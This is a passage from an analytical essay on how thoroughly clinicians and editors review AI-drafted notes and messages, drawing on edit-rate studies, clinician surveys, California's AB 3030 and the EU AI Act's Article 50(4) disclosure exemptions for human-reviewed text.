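This doesn't show that the 143 unedited notes were free of serious errors. About 8 of them (5.3 percent) would contain one if physicians had edited without noticing errors, and none would if physicians had caught every serious error. Taylor and colleagues are now comparing the vendor's edit measure with physicians' ratings, which could help decide between these possibilities. However, a physician who overlooked an error during the visit's paperwork might overlook it again when rating the note a few hours later.

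In the commentary *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), a medical billing analyst, reads much more into the figure. Bala describes nearly 15 percent of the pilot's notes as signed off without edits, omits that seven in eight notes had no measurement, and warns of "the quiet erosion of vigilance, one unedited note at a time". The pilot reports a single percentage for two months, so it cannot show whether vigilance declined over that period. Nor is the 14.9 percent evidence of automation bias, though such bias may well have affected some of these physicians.

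Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking unedited and heavily edited notes over time for early signs that physicians are reviewing differently. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be worth investigating, especially if the software hadn't changed and better drafts couldn't explain it.

### From 2 percent to 69 percent of words changed

The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one UC Davis physician to 69.3 percent for another. In a 400-word note, that would be about 8 changed words for the first physician and 277 for the second. The higher share does not necessarily mean that the second physician is more careful.

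Part of the gap may come from how the vendor calculates the measure:

share changed = (words added + replaced + deleted) / words in the final note

If a physician who likes short notes cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words, the share changed is 100 percent (200 deletions divided by 200 final words), even though the AI wrote every remaining word. If a physician adds 200 words below the same draft without reading it, the share changed is 33 percent (200 additions divided by 600 final words).

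Specialties also differed, but errors do not explain the pattern. In this table, a quality score of 4 means the physician found no error that carried more than a negligible risk.

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Lowest quality score | Notes with edit measure | Median share of words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family practice | 182 | 1.8 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 1.4 | 364 | 9.5% |
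| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.0 | 4 | 22.4% |
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 26 | 4.0 | 21 | 34.4% |

The ear, nose and throat specialists changed the most words, yet gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. There were only three specialists, and the drafts they rated may not be the ones whose edits were measured. Still, they were evidently rewriting text they didn't consider wrong.

Guo and colleagues sorted edits to AI-drafted visit notes at the University of California, Irvine, and found that 40 percent of the edited passages involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 30 percent involved symptoms. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of the AI scribe. Seventeen talked about correcting inaccuracies, 25 about meeting billing or legal standards, and 26 about making notes more professional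 or quicker to read. One neurosurgeon made sure that the note recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. That edit requires attention, but a surgeon could make it without checking the medication list.

Some careful habits also reduce the number of edits. Several clinicians had learned to say their findings aloud during the visit ("It looks like there's a rash on your right arm") or to sum up the plan at the end so the scribe would record it correctly. Others used the AI only for the sections of the note where they trusted it.

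A larger study from the same university, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared 71,173 sections of notes before and after editing. It sorted the 207 clinicians who had more than ten sections each into three types of editor: 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and 4 who made no measured change in any section. The statistical method produces as many groups as researchers request, and they requested three, so the groups are a convenient description but don't show that three kinds of clinician exist.

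Editing style did not differ significantly between specialties. Cho and colleagues suggest that personal style and risk tolerance matter more than specialty, but they inferred this from the text alone. Their measure also tracks only everyday and clinical terms from a dictionary, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension", so a clinician who corrected only doses could be counted among the four who changed nothing.

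Even so, a person who never edits is more worrying than a single unedited note. Let p be the share of drafts with a serious error. If errors occur independently, the chance that n drafts in a row contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5.3 percent of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, the chance that none does is 58 percent for 10 drafts, 7 percent for 50 and 0.4 percent for 100. A doctor who signed 100 such drafts without changing a word would almost certainly have signed at least one with a serious error, however closely they had read them. A manager who found such a doctor would first have to rule out edits made in another program, which the Swedish researchers couldn't do. This reasoning doesn't apply to the UC Davis physician whose edits averaged 1.9 percent, because changing eight words is enough to correct a false diagnosis.

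### Clinicians' own accounts of checking

Researchers can also ask clinicians how much they check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, published in October 2026, surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at one hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly said they verified an average of 70 percent of AI outputs line by line before entering them in the record. Most used ChatGPT for referral letters and discharge summaries, so their answers don't describe AI scribes that listen to visits.

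The 70 percent figure is a share of whole documents, not the share of each text that people read. Like Stanford's 20 percent, it is an average across people, so heavy and light users count equally.

A doctor who checks seven discharge summaries line by line and skims three translations of routine leaflets would truthfully report checking 70 percent of the documents. So would a doctor who checks the first seven summaries of the day, then gets tired and skims the last three. The survey's authors therefore caution that they can't tell selective review from complacency. The survey also doesn't establish that any unverified text entered the record unchanged, since a clinician can edit a document without checking every line.

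Of the 56 regular users, 36 had found an error that could have affected a patient's care. These 36 reported verifying 74 percent of outputs, and the others 64 percent. Finding an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they checked more outputs.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports more varied answers from 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes, surveyed in August 2025. About 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, and 16 percent said they corrected 10 percent of it or less. However, 44 percent said they found errors in only 10 to 30 percent of documentation. Some doctors may be editing accurate notes for style, as at UC Davis. Others may have thought the question was about the share of errors they corrected, and the paper describes the answers both ways.

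Both surveys rely on respondents' memory and honesty, and because checking is a professional duty, respondents have a reason to overstate how much of it they do. Even an accurate answer would not show what they checked the text against. Omissions were the most common fault in the UC Davis drafts, and reading line by line seldom reveals them. The Romanian researchers therefore recommend comparing discharge summaries and referral letters with the patient's record. A clinician could verify every line without making that comparison.

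## Two laws that exempt AI text a person has reviewed

Human review can also determine whether an organisation has to tell readers that AI wrote a text. California has required this disclosure for medical messages since January 2025, and the European Union has required it for certain published texts since August 2026. Both laws exempt text that a person has reviewed, whether or not that person changed it.

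### AB 3030 and the words "read and reviewed"

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about "patient clinical information". That term includes anything about a patient's health status but not scheduling, billing or other clerical matters, according to the full text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*. The law therefore requires a label on an AI message about a test result but not on a reminder to bring an insurance card.

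The label consists of a disclaimer that generative AI produced the communication, along with clear instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of letters, emails and similar messages, and has to stay visible throughout a continuous online chat.

Neither part is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. Physicians, nurses and pharmacists count, but receptionists don't. The reviewer doesn't have to be the sender, so a receptionist could send a message that a nurse had reviewed.

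Mondaq's *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* notes that the law sets no penalties of its own. Regulators enforce the rule through their existing powers. Licensed facilities and clinics that break it are subject to the state's licensing rules, and physicians are subject to action by the Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board.

California does not seem to have clarified the exemption since. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a notice in the Journal of Medical Regulation, repeats the words "read and reviewed" without explaining them. A newer law on AI in health care, AB 1979, passed in September 2026. Its official summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), describes the disclaimer rule as existing law and lists no change to it.

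AB 1979 does add a related duty, but legislators weakened it. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a clinical decision based on AI output. The final version requires clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise it. A clinic could show that a nurse had this ability by pointing to a working edit button and enough time to use it, but it would need evidence of what she did to show that she exercised her judgment.

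### A three-second check in a clinic

Suppose a patient in Sacramento asks whether her new tablets could be causing her dizziness. The software drafts a 60-word answer. A licensed nurse opens it and sends it unchanged three seconds later. The clinic adds no disclaimer.

AB 3030 settles most of this case. The message concerned the patient's health, so the clinic needed either a disclaimer or a review by a licensed provider. The nurse is licensed, but the law's words "read and reviewed" would add nothing if pressing send were enough. If she read only the first line and nobody else reviewed the draft, the clinic broke the law even if the advice was correct.

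It is less clear what review would have been enough. "Reviewed" presumably means more than "read", since the law uses both words, but the law doesn't specify whether the nurse has to check the patient's medication list or may rely on memory. It also doesn't require the review to catch errors, so the physicians who missed planted errors after reading the drafts would probably still qualify for the exemption. Sending wrong advice can separately breach the standard of care.

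A log could come close to proving that the nurse did not read the draft. At average reading speed, she would get through about 12 of the 60 words in three seconds. Before relying on that figure, an investigator would have to rule out some innocent explanations:

- She had opened the draft earlier and spent a minute on it. Reading-time logs like those in Groningen and San Diego count only from the last opening.
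- The whole draft was visible beside the patient's message before she clicked on it.
- Another licensed provider had already reviewed it under a different account.

A log showing three minutes instead would be weak evidence that she had reviewed the draft, unless it also showed that she looked up the medication list in that time.

AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to keep any record of review, and its text doesn't allocate the burden of proof. A detailed log protects careful clinics if they have to prove that a review took place. But if regulators have to prove that no review took place, a clinic with careless staff is better off without a log.

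### Which published texts Article 50(4) covers

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act deals with AI text that an organisation publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The organisation must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text, unless two conditions both hold: the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is a separate exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

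The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "published" as available to a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated readers. Private correspondence, even for professional purposes, and messages within an organisation don't count. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a Groningen doctor's reply to a patient or an email drafted in Gmail. A hospital's public web page about vaccination would probably be covered, since public health is one of the Commission's examples of public interest.

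The Commission also explains what counts as human review, which California has not done. Review means "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, and it must include checking the facts. Spell-checking and cursory approval don't qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, an article fails the test because a second AI system reviews and edits it and a human editor then makes only a superficial grammar check. Such an article could still need a label after many edits, some of them human, whereas an editor who checks every fact meets the review condition even without changing anything.

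The alternative, editorial control, is no easier to meet. It requires a responsible editor with the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. A written editorial policy is not enough, because the editor must exercise that control in practice.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A recent amendment gave developers of existing AI systems until 2 December to mark their output in machine-readable form, but it did not postpone the disclosure rule for publishers. Texts made public before August need no label, but a text generated in July and published in September needs one unless it qualifies for an exception.

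Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### A three-second check at a newspaper

Suppose a local newspaper in the EU has an AI system summarise a town council's decision in 300 words. An editor opens the summary and publishes it unchanged three seconds later, without labelling it as AI-generated.

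The Commission gives a summary of a council decision as an example of text on a matter of public interest, so the newspaper needs the exemption. It meets one of the two conditions because, as the publisher, it holds editorial responsibility. If the editor's three seconds were the only check, the newspaper does not meet the other condition as the Commission interprets it. An average reader would need about 76 seconds to read the summary, without verifying anything.

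The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court might require less review than the Commission does, for example by not making fact-checking a minimum requirement. It would also have to decide how much checking is enough for a short summary of an article that a journalist has already verified.

As in the clinic, the publishing log would be strong evidence about that editor but not about the newspaper as a whole, because a reporter might have compared the summary with the council's minutes in another program an hour earlier. The newspaper could support this with the reporter's comments, a marked-up copy or a record that the minutes were open at the time.

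Logs are stronger evidence of what happened after the review than of how carefully the reporter read. In the Commission's interpretation, any substantive change that an AI system makes after editorial sign-off voids the exemption. If the reporter approved the summary at 10:00 and a headline tool rewrote its first sentence at 10:05, a version history could prove the change almost beyond dispute.

AB 3030 has no such provision, but the same reasoning should apply to it. If a nurse reviews a draft, has the software shorten it and sends the new version without reading it, the patient receives text that nobody has reviewed.

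### How the EU dropped records of individual reviews

Publishers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The experts at first wanted much more documentation. The December version (European Commission, 2025) would have required a date for each review, but the March version (European Commission, 2026) dropped that requirement.

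| What publishers must document to use the exemption | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the organisation reviews texts, and with what staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That the published texts have undergone review | Yes | Yes | No |
| The date of review and the version approved | Yes | No | No |

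The final code states that signatories need not document individual reviews. Media companies that follow professional editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, authorities will focus on whether they follow the code. Publishers that don't sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the law, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

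If the newspaper in the example had signed the code, it could produce a sensible review policy and the name of a responsible editor. An authority would still need the publishing log, a witness or a complaint to discover the three-second check. Signing wouldn't make the unlabelled summary lawful, because the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Relying on a responsible person

The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists opposed the first draft's documentation rules, arguing in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that the rules would be difficult to implement and would create new problems for constitutionally protected freedoms. An authority that can demand proof of review for each article can also learn who worked on it and when. That could discourage journalists from reporting on the government, even if the authority never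 misuses the records.

The proposed records would also have been poor evidence. Software can automatically save the approval date and the approved version when an editor clicks "publish". An editor who approved a draft in three seconds would have left the same complete record as one who spent an hour checking the facts. Requiring a minimum reading time would hardly help, because people can leave a draft open while they do something else.

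A person who is responsible for a text can choose the checks that suit it. An editor may need to call the council about one figure and only glance at the rest, which a standard form would record poorly. Making someone responsible also adds no burden for the many texts that turn out to be fine, which matters to a small clinic or newspaper.

### Requiring evidence of review

Responsibility gives people a reason to review only if someone is likely to notice when they don't. Consider a person who cares about nothing but the penalty. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, c the chance that a review would catch it, d the chance that somebody traces an uncaught error back to that person, L their resulting loss and k the cost of reviewing. They will review the draft only if

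p × c × d × L > k

If p = 0.02, c = 1/3, d = 0.05 and L = $30,000, a review is worth $10 to the sender, who will do it if it takes a minute and that minute costs $3. If a better model cuts p to 0.002, the review is worth only $1 and the sender will skip it. The harm to the patient does not depend on d, so a review that isn't worth the sender's time may still be worth doing for the patient.

Real clinicians and editors have better motives than this, but the value of d is a weakness in both laws. A patient who receives an unlabelled message has no particular reason to suspect that AI wrote it, let alone that nobody read it before it was sent, so the violation itself, omitting the label, makes a complaint less likely.

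Even conscientious people can check poorly. Bonta, the legislator behind AB 1979, argued that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which systematically biased AI support lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 percent. An organisation can't learn whether its staff have this problem just by naming a responsible person, and that person may not know either.

These arguments support checking a sample of logged messages rather than requiring a dated approval for every text. A clinic could keep its ordinary logs, pick out messages that staff sent too quickly to have read, and examine a sample of them along with some slower ones. It would learn whether its exemption has a factual basis without making nurses fill in a form for each reply. A newspaper could run the same check internally and give an authority only the totals, which would reveal little about its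 reporting.

Such checks leave some individual cases unresolved, since staff may send a reply slowly and still not have read it carefully. A clinic that can't establish whether its staff review their drafts can take the simpler option of putting AB 3030's disclaimer and contact instructions on every AI-drafted message about a patient's health. The exemption is optional, so a clinic that does this doesn't need to prove that staff reviewed the messages.
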